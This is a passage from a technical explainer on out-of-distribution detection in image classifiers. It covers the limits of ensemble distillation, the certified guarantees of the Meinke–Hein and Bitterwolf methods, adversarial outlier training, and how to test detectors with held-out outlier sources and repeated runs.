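Both versions required training 100 networks before the final one. Detection improved as the number of bootstrap networks rose from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100. A version that needed less computation used 100 random dropout samples from one network, but its AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was only 89.1%. Distillation shifts computation from use to training, which makes sense for a model that will process many inputs and is seldom retrained.

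The distillation loss also has the familiar limitation that it compares the final network with the others only on training inputs. If the 100 networks disagree about an X-ray outside the training data, nothing trains the final network to reproduce their disagreement. Adding unlabelled X-rays to the distillation data would train it to do so, but the developers would then be choosing outliers again.

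### What the guarantees cover

Charpentier and colleagues prove that, for almost any input, a Natural Posterior Network's evidence falls to zero as the input is scaled up without limit. They assume that the encoder uses rectified linear units, that its features are linearly independent in every region of inputs, and that the density has bounded derivatives. Under these conditions, the features grow without limit as the input is scaled up, so the density, which integrates to one and can't have arbitrarily sharp spikes, must fall to zero.

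The theorem doesn't specify the distance at which the evidence becomes small. It is consistent with the result for house numbers with pixel values 255 times too large, but it doesn't cover ordinary house numbers or rule out feature collapse within the normal range of pixel values.

Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, build low confidence into the output. They estimate a density $f_{\text{in}}$ for the ID data and $f_{\text{out}}$ for the training outliers, and combine them with a classifier's probabilities $p_k$:

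$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_k(x) + \lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

No class can have a probability above $(r + 1/K)/(r+1)$, where $r = f_{\text{in}}/(\lambda f_{\text{out}})$ and $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $r = 0.01$, the limit is 10.9%, however confident the classifier is. Both $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are mixtures of bell curves, and the curves in $f_{\text{out}}$, the outlier density, are wider, so $r$ falls to zero far from the data. Their simple form also allows a bound on $r$ over a whole ball of inputs around a chosen point.

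The guarantee therefore covers distant inputs and any ball for which the computed bound is low. It doesn't ensure low confidence on an unfamiliar photograph near the ID data, where $f_{\text{in}}$ may be high.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) instead certifies a limit on the network's confidence under small changes to the input. The method assumes that an attacker can move each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, and calculates a range that contains every possible value at each layer in turn. For example, if $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a-3b$ lies between −0.1 and 0.9. The ranges at the last layer give an upper limit on the network's confidence for every permitted change. Training lowers this limit on the outliers.

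The certificate applies to one input and one value of $\varepsilon$. Anyone can compute the limit for a new unfamiliar image, but it may be too high to be useful. A low limit rules out over-confidence attacks of that size on that image. It doesn't cover attacks that use larger changes or rotations, or that make familiar images look unfamiliar, and it doesn't certify that the network classifies familiar images correctly.

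Training on adversarially altered outliers has a similar aim but provides no certificate. At each step, the developers search for a change $\delta$ that makes the network most confident, then penalise the confidence there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,\text{penalty}(x+\delta)$$

Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. The search may miss the worst change, so a low penalty shows only that this search didn't find a harmful one. The limit computed in certified training, by contrast, may be much worse than the true worst case, because its ranges treat quantities that vary together as independent and tend to widen with each layer.

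### Testing a network trained on outliers

Developers who still train on outliers should test on kinds of OOD data they withheld from both training and tuning. An experiment by Charpentier and colleagues shows how much this matters. They trained Prior Networks on MNIST digits with either uniform noise or pictures of clothes as outliers. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, in per cent, using total evidence as the score. The out-of-range images have pixel values up to 255 instead of 1.

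| Network | Clothes | Japanese characters | Clothes, out of range | Characters, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, noise as outliers | 72.2 | 53.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Prior Network, clothes as outliers | 100.0 | 78.1 | 87.5 | 9.1 |
| Posterior Network, no outliers | 97.2 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The network trained with clothes looks perfect when tested only on clothes. On handwritten Japanese characters it does much worse than the network trained without outliers, and on out-of-range characters it fails. A thorough test would group the available outliers by source, train with all the groups but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each group. The average over groups can hide a failure like the 9.1%, so the report should also give the worst result separately.

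Accuracy under covariate shift needs a separate test, because a network can improve its detection score by rejecting valid inputs that look unusual. Charpentier and colleagues used 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, and measured both accuracy and confidence at each level. For a deployed system, it is also useful to count the correct answers withheld. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 foggy photographs correctly but sends 400 of the 1,000 to a person, at least 300 of those checks are unnecessary, because only 100 photographs were misclassified.

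Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. In Shen and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the AUROC varied across five runs by 6.9 points for the Prior Network and by 0.6 for Belief Matching. A single run could therefore make the Prior Network look much better or worse than it is. Even its average of 72.6% is uncertain by about three points, if the 6.9 points are a standard deviation.

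To measure how much a network's uncertainty estimates depend on the choice of outliers, developers have to vary the outlier collection as well as the random seed. Training with four collections and five seeds for each takes 20 runs. If the estimates vary much more between collections than between seeds, they depend on which outliers the developers happened to collect.
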